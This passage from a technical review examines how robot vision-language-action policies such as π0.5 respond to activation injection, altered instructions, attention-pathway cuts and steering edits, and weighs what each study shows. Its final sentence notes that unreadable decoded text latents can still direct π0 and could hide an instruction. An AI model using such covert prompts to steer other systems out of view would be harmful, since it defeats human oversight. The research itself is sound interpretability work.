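Grant and colleagues did move the objects in their experiment on a physical arm. They trained π0.5 further on 335 demonstrations of seven tabletop tasks, and it then completed the tasks in 76.2% of trials. The tasks included putting a plush toy in a bowl and stacking a grey block on a blue one.

When activations from the block task were injected while the instruction named the toy, the arm did the block task in all 26 trials. When the tasks were swapped, it did the toy task in 18 of 26 trials and reached for the toy but failed to grasp it in the other eight. Without injection, the arm never did the task that the instruction didn't name in 49 trials, and with random activations it did so once in 48.

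Grant and colleagues then moved the object that task A required by 10 to 15 centimetres and injected A's activations again. In all 50 trials, the arm went to where the object had stood during the recording and closed its gripper there, even when the spot was empty. When they had swapped two blocks, the arm stacked them smoothly in the wrong order. They conclude that the injected activations contain a motor program tied to places in the workspace rather than a concept of the task.

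### Why the arm had to repeat the movement

The conclusion is right about those activations, but the experiment could hardly have come out differently, because only a final conversion into commands follows layer 17. Once the experimenters overwrite that layer, the camera images cannot affect the output.

The arithmetic of flow matching makes this precise. The action expert starts from noise $\varepsilon$ and adds the direction it predicts in each of $K$ passes. In the original run of task A, this gives the commands

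$$a_A=\varepsilon_A+\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}v_k^A .$$

During injection, the predicted directions $v_k^A$ are the recorded ones, while the run has its own starting noise $\varepsilon_B$. The result is

$$\varepsilon_B+\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}v_k^A=a_A+(\varepsilon_B-\varepsilon_A).$$

In the earlier example, the noise was −0.5, the directions added up to 2.5, and the arm moved 2 centimetres. If the new run starts from noise of 0.3, the same directions move the arm 2.8 centimetres. The arm moves 0.8 centimetres further because the starting noise is 0.8 higher.

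Grant and colleagues derive this result in an appendix. On the physical arm, the extra term made the injection less effective, so they removed it by reusing the noise from the original run. In simulation, this reproduced A's commands exactly. Two tests with fresh noise produced commands that differed from A's by 2.18 and 3.73, while A's commands had a size of only 1.03. The main simulated runs did not reuse the original noise, which probably helps explain why their cosines with A were far from 1.

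With matched noise, the physical arm received a recording of the commands from task A, and it went back to the old place 50 times out of 50 because those commands led there. A policy with an excellent representation of the block in its earlier layers would have done the same.

If an experimenter ran the same experiment on the Sokoban network, replacing the activations just before its output with a recording from another level, the character would make the recorded moves and walk into walls. This would not show that the network doesn't plan. Other experiments have traced how it builds its routes, and the recording would enter after that planning had finished.

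The injection therefore supports only a limited claim about late layers. By the end of the action expert, π0.5 has turned whatever it represents into specific movements, and its activations no longer refer to the object in a way the rest of the network could use to find it. This is expected of layers that produce movement commands. The injection doesn't show what the policy represented in earlier layers.

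### Weaker, reordered and earlier injections

The most relevant variation in the appendices would be injecting activations into earlier layers. π0.5's action expert reads from the vision-language model at every layer, so after an injection at layer 5, for example, the remaining layers could still use the current image. If the arm then went to A's object in its new place, the injected activations would represent something like the object, but if it went to the old place, they would already encode coordinates. Repeating the test at each layer would show where the representation changes from object to coordinates. Grant and colleagues do not report override rates for the early layers of this expert.

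They do report earlier injections for OpenVLA-OFT, which has 7 billion parameters and no separate action expert. In each run, they overwrote either one of five layers, ranging from the first to the last, or all five. The 77.9% rate combines these six conditions. Overwriting the last layer or all five leaves the network little chance to correct anything. Even if those two conditions redirected the arm every time, the other four must have redirected it in about two thirds of their runs to produce that average.

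So early injections probably worked on this model too. But OpenVLA-OFT processes images, instructions and movements together in one network. When the two runs had inputs of different lengths, Grant and colleagues didn't change the image and word activations. Otherwise, they seem to have overwritten the whole layer, which would also have erased B's scene and left the later layers with no new position to respond to.

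Injection at partial strength gives the policy more influence. The experimenters mixed the activations in the same two layers of π0.5,

$$h=(1-\alpha)\,h_{\text{live}}+\alpha\,h_A ,$$

and ran 35 trials at each value of $\alpha$.

| Strength $\alpha$ | Followed A | Completed B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 of 35 | 34 of 35 |
| 0.25 | 4 of 35 | 19 of 35 |
| 0.5 | 34 of 35 | 3 of 35 |
| 0.75 | 35 of 35 | 5 of 35 |
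| 1 | 35 of 35 | 4 of 35 |

Simple mixing would explain why A wins almost every time at half strength. The experimenters mix A in twice, once in each layer. If the second layer mostly passes on what it receives, mixing at half strength leaves only $0.5\times0.5=25\%$ of the live activations, while mixing at $\alpha=0.25$ leaves about 56%. The arm thus switches to A roughly when A's share becomes the larger one. Grant and colleagues also interpret the result as a gradual bias, not as a stored program that switches on.

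Another variation tests whether timing matters. Normally, the experimenters inject each step of task A at the same-numbered step of task B, even if the arm is reaching in one and lifting in the other. When they matched the runs by stage of movement instead, the override rate on π0.5 was 94.4%, compared with 100% normally. In five of the nine task pairs, matching changed nothing because the steps already corresponded.

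With A's steps in random order, the override rate was still 87.0%. This is hard to reconcile with the idea of a motor program, because an arm that receives a scrambled sequence can't be carrying out the task. The arm counts as following A because its commands point, on average, more in A's direction than in B's. On three other versions of π0.5, where matching changed about 70% of the steps, both matching and scrambling lowered the rate to around 70%. Order therefore has some effect, but much of the override rate does not depend on it.

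Grant and colleagues also varied the amount of training data, and π0.5 followed A in 54 of 54 injected runs with 168, 512 or 1,693 demonstrations. They predict that injection will become less effective as training data becomes more varied, rather than just larger. That seems unlikely for injection into the last two layers with matched noise, because this replays the recording regardless of how the policy learned.

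The paper acknowledges that its injections put the network into states it does not normally enter. Only 0.4% of the injected activations at layer 16 fell within the range that covers 95% of ordinary ones. Random activations were at least as unusual and did not make the arm follow A, so unusual activations alone do not explain the override. The paper also does not test whether the recorded movements are relative to the room or to the layout of the scene, which would require shifting everything in the simulation together. Its physical results cover one model and one pair of tasks.

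### What the policy does without injection

The best evidence about the whole policy comes from runs in which nobody edits its activations. Without injection, the physical arm went to the object that had moved 10 to 15 centimetres. Grant and colleagues conclude that the fixed coordinates belong to the injected program. The complete policy must have used the object's current position, at least for a shift of that size.

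π0.5 did worse in other unedited runs. It missed the moved basket with the soup, and it does badly on benchmarks that relocate objects. On one long simulated task, it failed from all 25 starting layouts in one range but succeeded from 23 of 25 and 20 of 25 in the neighbouring ranges. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded from 23 of the 25 layouts where π0.5 always failed, so they were not too hard in general. Such failures show that the policy is context-bound, but they don't by themselves show whether it went to a remembered place or went to the right object and handled it badly.

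In another experiment, Grant and colleagues disabled individual features inside GR00T during different parts of a run. Disabling them only in the early part lowered the success rate by 29.7 percentage points, almost as much as disabling them throughout (30.5 points). Disabling them only in the middle or late part lowered it by about 14 points. This pattern fits a policy that chooses a movement at the start and then runs it to the end, which is what the researchers inferred in an earlier draft. But a policy that kept checking its target could show the same pattern, because early errors compound.

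Together, the unedited runs fit what Chen and colleagues found when they shifted and swapped objects. π0.5 can follow an object that is near its familiar place, but the familiar layout still strongly influences what it does.

### A part that selects and a part that executes

Grant and colleagues propose that in VLAs with separate parts, the vision-language part holds the goal and selects what to do, while the action expert holds the coordinates and generates the movement.

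SmolVLA provides some of the clearest evidence. The arm tended to reach for the wrong place after an injection into the model's action expert, and to stall until time ran out after an injection into its vision-language part. Probes for the physical state of the robot and its surroundings reached 58% of the best achievable score in the action expert, compared with 13% in the vision-language part.

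Probes alone give weaker evidence that the goal is in the vision-language part of π0.5. A classifier could identify the task with 76.4% accuracy from the best layer of that part, compared with 62.6% from the last layer of the action expert. The gap shrinks from 14 percentage points to 10 when the best layer of each is compared, and to 6 when the last layer of each is compared, so the expert also contains considerable information about the task. In GR00T, disabling any layer of the action-generating part reduced success to zero, while the policy often still worked without one of the layers that process vision and language. This shows that the robot can't act without its action generator, but it doesn't show what either part represents.

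Editing a policy's activations provides better support. In four of the five VLAs, changing activations in the vision-language part could make the robot carry out a chosen task when the instruction was missing. This is good evidence that the choice of task passes through that part.

Selecting a task is different from having a goal. One part of a jukebox selects a record and another plays it, but neither represents anything the music is meant to achieve. The vision-language part could send the expert a label for a stored movement, or it could send which object matters and where it is now, and leave the expert to work out a path. Both arrangements fit the division of labour and would produce the same replay after an injection at layers 16 and 17. On the physical arm, the unedited policy reached the object after the object had moved, so a label for a fixed movement would not have been enough.

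## What does an instruction change in a robot's behaviour?

If the vision-language part of a policy selects what the robot does, a different instruction should send the arm somewhere else. Researchers can check this by changing the words, the scene or both, without editing any activations. Most have used LIBERO, which has four suites of simulated tasks. In the Object suite, the arm puts one of ten groceries in a basket. In the Spatial suite, it picks up a bowl that the instruction identifies by its location. Tasks in the Long suite have several steps. The ten tasks in the Goal suite share one scene, so only the instruction distinguishes them.

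### Moved objects and meaningless instructions

LIBERO's standard test scenes are almost identical to its training scenes, so a policy can do well by repeating what it learned. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tests policies on larger changes to the scenes and instructions. It covers π0.5, its predecessor π0, and OpenVLA, the model from which OpenVLA-OFT was developed, and reports success rates above 90% for all three on the standard benchmark. When the objects were moved, OpenVLA and π0 fell to 0%, and π0.5's highest success rate was 38%, on the Goal suite.

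In other trials, the instruction was to put the salad dressing in the basket. When alphabet soup stood in the dressing's place, the arm took the soup, and when nothing stood there, the gripper closed on air. When the instruction was changed to "fdsgfdsgsd", the arm still fetched the salad dressing.

The trials without salad dressing are weaker evidence than they seem, because the demonstrations never showed an arm declining a task. Even a policy that looked for the salad dressing and failed to find it would have had to produce some movement. The meaningless instruction is more informative, because it shows that the image of the scene was enough to trigger the usual movement.

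A policy can also score 0% while reaching for the right object. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reran the tests with moved objects and recorded what the gripper first closed on. On the Spatial suite, SmolVLA closed on the right bowl in 88.8% of runs but never completed a task. Averaged over three suites, π0 succeeded in 7.5% of runs and π0.5 in 31.7%. The Object suite fits the original account better, since every policy except π0.5 closed first on the requested object in fewer than 1% of runs.

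### Asking for a different object

Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, kept the scene and changed the request, for example from alphabet soup to tomato sauce. Success fell nearly to zero, and the arm tended to fetch the original object. This helps to explain why rewording the instruction, which lowered success by 25.3 percentage points on average, did less harm than almost any other change they made. A policy that ignores the instruction is unaffected by rewording, so this result does not show that the policies understood the new wording.

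The table shows the success rates Grant and colleagues measured with the usual instruction and with an empty one.

| Policy | Object | Spatial | Long | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 91.0% → 31.6% | 91.0% → 55.0% | 86.4% → 56.6% | 92.6% → 5.8% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100% → 96% | 92% → 58% | – | 98% → 12% |
| X-VLA | 100% → 60% | 98% → 48% | 87.6% → 28.0% | 94% → 10% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 93% → 70% | – | 83% → 67% | 97% → 0% |
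| SmolVLA | 89.2% → 0% | – | – | – |

The Goal suite gives the clearest result. A policy that always did the same one of the ten tasks would succeed 10% of the time, and none of the four did much better than that without an instruction, so the instruction must determine which task they do. In the other suites, the scene partly reveals the task, and the policies often succeed without an instruction. Fei and colleagues also found that OpenVLA-OFT hardly needs an instruction on the Object suite. But they report a large drop in success only on the Long suite, which is hard to reconcile with the table, where OpenVLA-OFT succeeds only 12% of the time on the Goal suite without an instruction.

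SmolVLA may instead have scored 0% because its LIBERO version breaks down when the input looks unfamiliar. In a small follow-up, that version also failed in all 12 runs with an empty, one-word or irrelevant instruction, and succeeded in 11 of 12 with the right one. On the easy tasks of another benchmark, MetaWorld, a different version of SmolVLA succeeded 85% of the time with an instruction and 82% without one. An empty prompt can therefore make a policy fail even if the policy makes little use of what instructions mean.

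Instructions that name the wrong object avoid this problem because they still look like ordinary instructions. On the Object suite, GR00T N1.5 completed the original task in 50% of runs with these instructions, and X-VLA did so in 60% to 90%.

Grant and colleagues also told π0.5 not to do a task. It did the task in 29 of 30 runs, compared with 26 of 30 under the normal instruction. The difference is too small to be meaningful, but the negation clearly did not stop the arm. Probably no demonstration paired "do not" with an arm that held still, so the policy had no reason to learn what the words require. Even a policy that found the named object and went to it would have failed this test.

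The instruction does affect the network's internal activations. Probes on the late layers of each policy could identify which kind of prompt it had received with over 99% accuracy. This is easy to do, because an empty prompt and one that begins with "do not" differ in obvious ways. Information that a probe can find also does not necessarily affect the robot's movement.

### Which words affect the prediction?

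Wulff and Cangelosi looked for the parts of an instruction that do affect the movement. They took 10,000 moments from recorded demonstrations of the Long suite and altered the instruction in five ways: replacing words with synonyms, replacing them with more general terms (such as "fruit" for "apple"), reversing directions such as "left", naming objects that were not in the scene, or deleting the whole instruction. They measured how much each layer of the action expert contributed to the change in prediction error.

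In GR00T N1.7, a later version of the humanoid model, reversing a direction in the instruction had the largest effect in the early layers, and deleting the instruction had the largest effect in the late ones. Naming an absent object had about as little effect as using a synonym. A likely reason is that only "left" or "right" specifies which of two plates to use, whereas the rest of the scene still indicates the task when the named object is absent.

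The ranking is doubtful for π0.5. Wulff and Cangelosi estimated most effects with a fast approximation and checked some layers by replacing the activations. The two methods agreed closely for GR00T, with a correlation of 0.946. For π0.5, the correlation was 0.089, and the effect of reversed directions changed sign.

Neither policy controlled a robot in this study. The moments also came from all stages of the demonstrations, and an arm already holding an object needs little instruction to continue. The results may therefore understate how much the instruction matters at the start, when the policy has to choose where to move the arm.

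### Three places where the gripper could close

The arm that went for the soup instead of the tomato sauce ignored the new words. But an arm that responds to new words may only be going to the named object's usual place. Zhang and colleagues designed a test that separates these cases. They left five Object-suite scenes unchanged and requested a different object in each. They chose objects that were not standing in their own usual places, so the gripper had three distinct places to go:

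- the place of the object that this scene's original task asks for
- the place where the newly requested object stood in its own demonstrations
- the place where the requested object was now

If the arm goes to the first place, the familiar scene is determining its movement whatever the instruction, which Zhang and colleagues call a scene shortcut. If it goes to the second, the instruction is triggering a movement to a remembered place, which is an instruction shortcut. The arm has found the object only if it goes to the third. The researchers recorded where the gripper first closed, so clumsy handling afterwards did not affect the result.

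| Policy | Runs | Scene's usual place | Requested object's usual place | Requested object | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| TurboVLA | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SmolVLA | 200 | 167 | 30 | 0 | 3 |
| π0 | 200 | 0 | 197 | 0 | 3 |
| π0-FAST | 200 | 3 | 191 | 0 | 6 |
| π0.5 | 200 | 36 | 157 | 2 | 5 |

OpenVLA-OFT, SmolVLA and the small, fast policy TurboVLA took the scene shortcut. π0, π0.5 and π0-FAST (a variant of π0 that encodes movements differently) took the instruction shortcut. None of the six went to the requested object more than twice.

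In a second test, the researchers kept the usual instruction but swapped the positions of the requested object and another object. Five of the policies closed the gripper at the requested object's old position in 796 of 800 runs and never on the object itself. π0.5 went to the old position in 121 of 200 runs and to the moved object in 42.

### Seeing the object without reaching for it

Zhang and colleagues then asked why π0.5 was different. These networks divide the image into patches and the instruction into word fragments, and keep a list of activations, called a token, for each piece. Each layer updates every token with information from other tokens, weighted by proportions called attention. The attention from an object's name to the patches showing that object indicates whether the network connects the two.

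In π0.5, the share of attention from a wine bottle's name to the bottle's new position rose from 0% to 30% when the researchers moved the bottle. Across nine moved objects, attention from the name to the object was 6.4 times the average for the image. In the four other policies they measured, it was 0.8 to 1.5 times the average.

The three π models all started from the same vision-language model, PaliGemma, whose attention follows objects when they are moved. π0 and π0-FAST had lost this ability after their general robot training, before any training on LIBERO. π0.5 kept it, but its arm usually went to the object's old position, which Zhang and colleagues call "Seeing Is Not Reaching".

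### Two routes from the instruction to the movement

Attention shows where information could flow, but not whether the robot's movement depends on it. In π0.5, the instruction can reach the tokens that become movement commands by two pathways. On the grounding pathway, image patches attend to the instruction, and the movement tokens then attend to the patches. On the direct pathway, the movement tokens attend to the instruction itself. To test whether movement depends on a pathway, the researchers set the relevant attention to zero in every layer, which cuts that pathway and leaves the other open.

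Zhang and colleagues ran both cuts on the scenes with swapped objects. In two of the five tasks, the moved object stood where another task's object usually stands, so an arm that arrived there might have been following a habit. They did not count these arrivals as reaching the object. By this stricter count, the unaltered policy reached the object in 29 of 200 runs.

| Pathway cut | Closed on the moved object | Closed at the old place | Completed the task |
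|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29 | 119 | 15 |
| Grounding | 0 | 112 | 5 |
| Direct | 64 | 61 | 81 |
| Both | 4 | 86 | 8 |

Completed tasks can outnumber reaches because the strict count applies only to reaches.

Cutting the grounding pathway in π0.5 eliminated every reach, so the policy was using the object's location as well as computing it. Cutting the direct pathway more than doubled the number of reaches, so something on that pathway had been pulling the arm away from the object. A cut that only disrupted the policy would not be expected to improve its aim. In a repeat with 250 runs per condition, reaches fell from 35 to 0 with the grounding pathway cut and rose to 71 with the direct pathway cut. In π0, neither cut produced any reaches, as expected of a network whose attention does not follow the object.

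In the original scenes, π0.5 still closed on the object in 199 of 200 runs without the direct pathway and in 213 of 250 runs without the grounding pathway. Both pathways lead the robot to the same spot when everything is in its usual place.

To find out what the direct pathway carries, the researchers instructed the image patches and the movement tokens separately. In a scene where the orange juice had been moved, the patches received the usual instruction. When the movement tokens received an instruction for a second object, the arm went to that object's usual place in 16 of 50 runs. It never went there when the tokens received the usual instruction or none. An instruction on this pathway can therefore send the arm to the remembered place of the object it names.

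The two pathways separate looking from remembering imperfectly. The instruction's tokens already contain information from the image when the movement tokens use them. Image patches that contain information from the instruction may also steer the arm toward a familiar place.

### Strengthening one pathway and weakening the other

Zhang and colleagues turned the two cuts into a correction, which they call Pathway-Separated Guidance. At each step from noise to movement, π0.5 predicts a direction $v$. The correction also computes $v_{\text{no grounding}}$ and $v_{\text{no direct}}$, the directions that the network predicts with one pathway cut. The differences measure what each pathway contributes:

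$$v_g=v-v_{\text{no grounding}},\qquad v_d=v-v_{\text{no direct}}.$$

The policy then follows

$$\tilde v=v+5v_g-v_d$$

instead of $v$.

Suppose the object has moved to the right of its old place, and positive numbers mean rightward movement. The network predicts −1.0, so the arm would go left. With the grounding pathway cut it predicts −1.5, and with the direct pathway cut it predicts 0.2. Then $v_g=0.5$ and $v_d=-1.2$, and the corrected direction is $-1.0+2.5+1.2=2.7$. The arm now goes right, without being told where the object is and without any change to the network's weights.

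On Object-suite scenes with moved objects, the correction raised π0.5's rate of reaching the object from 22.0% to 52.6% and its success rate from 16.6% to 40.8%. On the standard tasks, its success rate fell slightly, from 96.7% to 95.2%. An older method, which amplifies the effect of the whole instruction, strengthens both pathways. When the object was alphabet soup, this method lowered the number of runs that reached it from 21 to 5 out of 50, and most runs ended where the soup used to be.

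The correction's effect varied widely between objects. With the correction, the robot reached for the milk in 46 of 50 runs, up from 0. The robot never reached for the barbecue sauce, the ketchup or the salad dressing, with or without it. The barbecue sauce's name directs little of the model's attention to the bottle, so the correction had nothing useful to amplify. The correction also did little for π0, which reached the moved object in 6 of 500 runs.

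π0.5 also reached the object less often the farther the object had moved. In a separate set of scenes that left the old place empty, the unaltered policy succeeded in 179 of 200 runs when the object had moved less than 20 centimetres, 16 of 143 at 20 to 30 centimetres, and none of 246 beyond that. The correction raised these counts to 196, 67 and 17.

These distances help to interpret earlier results with π0.5, whose physical arm followed an object that had moved 10 to 15 centimetres. π0-FAST's attention does not follow moved objects, yet in the Goal suite it reached 80% of targets that had moved less than 20 centimetres. It reached 3% of those that had moved more than 30 centimetres. A policy can therefore reach a named object that has moved a short distance without first locating it, by starting toward the familiar place and correcting its course once the object is near the gripper. This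 is consistent with a habit that uses visual feedback.

### Does the scene or the instruction decide?

Fei and colleagues conclude that policies tend to ignore language, and Grant and colleagues conclude that "visual context dominates action generation". But Chen and colleagues found that instructions retrieve familiar movements, and Zhang and colleagues' results for the π models agree. Much of the disagreement comes from generalising across policies that respond differently to instructions. OpenVLA-OFT, which provides some of the strongest evidence for ignoring language, went to the scene's usual place in every run with a changed request, while π0 never went there in such runs.

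Removing the instruction shows whether a policy needs one, and changing it shows whether the policy responds to it. On the Object suite, π0.5 completed 31.6% of tasks with no instruction, but when the instruction named a different object, the arm usually went to where that object is normally placed. SmolVLA failed without an instruction, but mostly went to the same place whatever object the instruction named. It seems to need a normal-looking sentence to act, but to make little use of its meaning.

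One of Grant and colleagues' arguments for visual dominance is weaker than the behavioural tests. They gave π0.5 an empty prompt and inserted activations recorded from its vision-language part during a run with the correct prompt. This raised success on the Goal suite from 6% to 80%. But the vision-language part processes the instruction together with the images, so the recorded activations also contained the missing instruction, and the result does not show that vision alone was enough to do the tasks.

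The two shortcuts can also operate in the same policy. In the Object suite's demonstrations, the requested object always stands in one of two fixed places. When Zhang and colleagues cut both pathways in π0.5, so that no instruction could reach the movement tokens, the arm still went to one of those places in 160 of 200 runs. The image alone was enough to send it there. The instruction then influences which of the two places the arm goes to. In the orange juice scene with no instruction, it went to the second object's usual place in 30 of 50 runs. When only the movement tokens received the instruction for that object, it went there in all 50.

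In the scene shortcut, the image as a whole triggers a habitual movement, so the images can strongly influence what the robot does even when the requested object's current position has very little effect. "Vision dominates" is therefore misleading if it suggests that the policy looks for the object.

### A weak tendency toward the named object

For some objects, π0.5 has a tendency to go to the named object, but a stronger habit often overrides it. The pathway cuts are good evidence for this because they change the arm's behaviour in opposite directions. They also come close to Schulz and Scheuber's silencing test for habits, since blocking the direct pathway let the object's location control the arm more often.

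The tendency is limited. Even without the direct pathway, the arm went to the old place almost as often as to the moved object (61 runs against 64). When Zhang and colleagues changed the request instead of moving the object, their correction raised the reaching rate on the Object suite only from 13.0% to 23.0%. All the pathway experiments used one simulated arm and LIBERO scenes, so the balance between habit and object could differ in a policy with more varied training.

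This tendency has one feature of a portable goal, since it directs the arm to an object in a new place. But it does not show that π0.5 pursues an outcome, such as having the object in the basket, rather than just the object. We can't determine this from the runs with "do not", because they used familiar scenes, where habit alone would have completed the task. Repeating them with the object moved and the direct pathway cut would show whether the remaining tendency responds to anything in the instruction besides the object's name.

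## Can a robot policy be given a new task by editing its activations?

Amplifying one pathway in π0.5 made the arm reach for moved objects more often, but the instruction still set the task. An experimenter can also try to set the task by giving the network activations that represent a different one. If a policy represents its goal separately from the movements used to reach it, changing that representation should redirect the movements, much as changing one activation sent the maze mouse to a new square.

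The easiest change to make by editing a policy's activations is to adjust a movement, for example by slowing it down. An edit can also make the policy switch to another task it has learned, or combine parts of learned tasks in a new way. The hardest change would be to give the policy a new goal, so that it brought about something that was not the goal of any of its training tasks and found its own way to do so when the scene changed.

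### Adjusting a movement

Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, edited the speed and height of a robot's movements. Each layer of a VLA's language model contains a block of neurons that adds

$$\sum_i f_i(x)\,w_i$$

to the activations. Here $x$ is the block's input, $f_i(x)$ is how active neuron $i$ is, and $w_i$ is a fixed list of numbers. The researchers checked which words in the model's vocabulary each $w_i$ resembled most, and grouped neurons whose words had to do with slowness, for example. During a run, they set $f_i$ to the same constant for every neuron in a group.

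In simulation, the "fast" groups of neurons made OpenVLA's gripper move 27.73% further on average than the "slow" groups. On a physical arm, π0-FAST carried a toy penguin lower than usual with the "low" neurons switched on, but the "high" neurons made little difference. The "slow" neurons reduced the speed of the policy's proposed commands for carrying a toy seal, but the "fast" neurons did not increase it. The arm never carried out those edited commands, because the researchers had the unedited policy control it so that they could compare all the proposals in the same situations.

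In *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026), the size of the edit depends on the network's current state. A probe with weights $W$ reads some property from the activations, such as how high the arm will lift an object. If the reading $\hat\xi$ is below the desired minimum $\xi_{\min}$, the program adds

$$u=(\xi_{\min}-\hat\xi)\,\frac{W}{\lVert W\rVert^2},$$

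which is the smallest change that brings the reading up to the minimum. Suppose $W=(0.3,\,0.4)$, the reading is 0.12 metres and the minimum is 0.20. The edit is then $(0.096,\,0.128)$, and it raises the reading by $0.3\times0.096+0.4\times0.128=0.08$. If the reading is already high enough, the program adds nothing.

With this method, π0.5 kept its lifts above or below a set height far more often and still completed most of its LIBERO tasks. The unedited policy rarely proposed such movements. Fewer than 10% of its runs met the limit, even when the researchers sampled up to 100 candidates at each planning step and picked the most suitable. The edit can therefore produce movements outside the policy's usual range. But clipping the commands after the network had produced them also worked well, so control over lift height is weak evidence of what a policy represents.

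The same method changed how π0.5 grasped objects. A physical arm grasped a mug of coffee by its handle in 74% of runs, compared with 14% without the edit and 46% with a modified prompt.

*Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)* (Miao, Kim and colleagues, 2026) keeps the task the same and tries to improve the robot's performance on it. The method uses a few successful and failed runs to find activation patterns typical of success, then pulls the activations toward those patterns in later runs. Success rates rose by about 20 percentage points in simulation and 40 on real robots. The paper concludes that VLAs often have the knowledge a task requires but fail to retrieve it when they produce movements. That may be true, but the patterns could also reflect something as simple as a steady approach or a well-placed wrist, in which case strengthening them would help even a policy that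 was only replaying a movement.

### Choosing among learned tasks

Grant and colleagues edited the choice of task in five VLAs, and got four of them to do a chosen task without an instruction. They replaced the instruction with filler words of the same length. At those word positions, they either added the difference between the activations that the true instruction and the filler produce, or copied in the average activations from the true instruction. The table shows how many runs completed the chosen task with the more successful edit for each policy.

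| | π0.5 | SmolVLA | X-VLA | GR00T N1.5 | OpenVLA-OFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True instruction | 139 of 150 | 46 of 50 | 86 of 90 | 91 of 100 | 30 of 30 |
| Filler, no edit | 12 of 150 | 0 of 50 | 2 of 90 | 3 of 100 | 6 of 30 |
| Filler, edited | 137 of 150 | 44 of 50 | 50 of 90 | 93 of 100 | 8 of 30 |
| Filler, random edit of equal size | 6 of 150 | 0 of 150 | 3 of 90 | 10 of 100 | 6 of 30 |

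In π0.5, adding a single direction to the activations at every word position in layer 2 gave the policy a new task in 113 of 150 runs. In a pilot experiment, no edit tried at layers 9 or 13 worked, which suggests that the network processes the instruction in its early layers.

The activations came from runs of the same task in the same scene, so the edit only put back what the instruction would have supplied. Grant and colleagues did not test the edit against a competing instruction. Every object was also in its usual place, so the arm may have moved to memorized positions.

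Grant and colleagues also tried a much smaller edit in the last layer of π0.5's action expert, where a set of 20 of the 1,024 activations is enough to identify the task. When they replaced those 20 with values from another task, π0.5 still completed the original task every time in three of the five pairs of tasks, and 67% of the time in a fourth. They take this as evidence that the layer keeps the identity of the task separate from the movement. However, replacing 15 activations linked to the direction of movement did equally little harm, so both edits may have been too small to matter.

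Other studies have changed which object a robot picks up. Buurmeijer and colleagues gave π0.5 a choice between a banana and a metal fork to put in a blender. The arm took the banana in 52% of 50 runs without an edit and in all 50 with one. When the choice was between a glass bowl and a plastic one for an oven, the edit raised the share of glass bowls from 48% to 100%. The researchers did not evaluate whether the arm then finished the task. The unedited policy already took each object about half the time, so the edit selected between two actions the policy already performed. If the banana always lay on the same side, the edit could also have selected a side rather than an object.

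These edits require someone to decide in advance which property to look for. A sparse autoencoder avoids this. It is a small network that learns to rewrite each list of activations as a sum of a few items, called features, from a large dictionary. Features often correspond to something recognisable, such as an object or a type of movement, and an experimenter can strengthen or weaken them one at a time. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026) used such features to steer π0.5, including its choice of object when the instruction was empty. They also found features tied to single training episodes, and report that further training on small datasets makes such memorisation worse.

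*Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) provides the best evidence that an edit can select an object wherever it stands. Each of its features has three numbers instead of one, because a single number cannot capture a property like position. The researchers told the robot to put an object, such as an apple, in a basket. An automated search found a few features, two or three on average, that could be edited at the word "apple" to send the arm to a banana instead. The researchers then kept the edit fixed and ran new trials with three pairs of objects, placing the objects and the basket at random each time. In all 60 trials, the arm went for the object that the edit selected, and in 56 it put that object in the basket. With ordinary one-number features, the arm went for the selected object in 53 trials and put it in the basket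 in 45.

This passes the test in which the experimenter swaps the red and blue bins. The object is in a new place in each trial, so a fixed edit can't contain its position. Later layers must have found the object in the image, which they could not do after the injections at the end of π0.5's action expert. The edit also overrode an instruction that named something else.

In the same study, editing other parts of the network could also redirect the arm's first predicted movement. The word edit in layer 3 changed which object the policy targeted. Edits to the image activations in layer 7 changed where it located each object, and edits in layer 23 changed the position it was about to reach for. These results are consistent with a network that starts with an object and ends with coordinates. The researchers tested the image and position edits only on predictions, not by having the robot carry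 out a whole task.

### Two meanings of "task vector"

Researchers use the term "task vector" for two different things. It can mean activations averaged over many runs of a task. Adding these to the activations in a new run can make the network do that task, while its weights stay the same. It can also mean the difference between the weights of two trained models,

$$\tau=\theta_{\text{task}}-\theta_{\text{base}},$$

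where $\theta_{\text{base}}$ stands for the weights of a general model and $\theta_{\text{task}}$ for its weights after further training on a task. Adding $\tau$ to the weights of a compatible model is meant to give it the effects of that training, and adding the differences for two tasks is meant to produce a model that can do both.

A weight difference contains whatever the extra training taught, so if a robot does a new task after someone adds one to its policy's weights, the skill may have come from that training. When someone adds averaged activations instead, the original weights still produce every movement, so success shows that the network already had the skills the task requires.

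### Chaining two learned tasks

In *VLAs are Confined yet Capable of Generalizing to Novel Instructions*, Li (2025) used text latent interpolation, a method based on averaged activations, to make π0 do tasks it had not been trained on. π0 had learned to put the cream cheese in the bowl and to put the bowl on top of the cabinet, but it usually failed when asked to put the cream cheese on top of the cabinet.

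1. Run π0 on 20 demonstrations of each learned task. In every layer and at every time step, record the activations at the positions of the instruction's words.
2. Average these over time steps and demonstrations. This gives one set of activations, called a text latent, for each task: $T_1$ for the cheese in the bowl and $T_2$ for the bowl on the cabinet.
3. Give π0 the new instruction and let it act.
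4. At each time step $i$, change the activations $h(i)$ at the word positions to

$$h'(i)=h(i)+(1-2\alpha)(T_1-T_2),\qquad \alpha=i/\lambda,$$

where $\lambda$ is about as many steps as a task usually takes and $\alpha$ stops rising at 1.

If one activation averages 3 in $T_1$ and 1 in $T_2$, the edit adds 2 to it at the start, adds nothing halfway through, and subtracts 2 at the end. The policy therefore starts as if doing $T_1$ and finishes as if doing $T_2$.

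A text latent encodes its task. With a blank instruction, π0 completed between 16% and 28% of the tasks in three LIBERO suites, and adding the right text latent raised this to between 81% and 94%. Li also converted text latents back into the nearest words in the model's vocabulary. Most of the strings were unreadable to people, but many still got π0 to do the right task, so someone could use them to hide an instruction.

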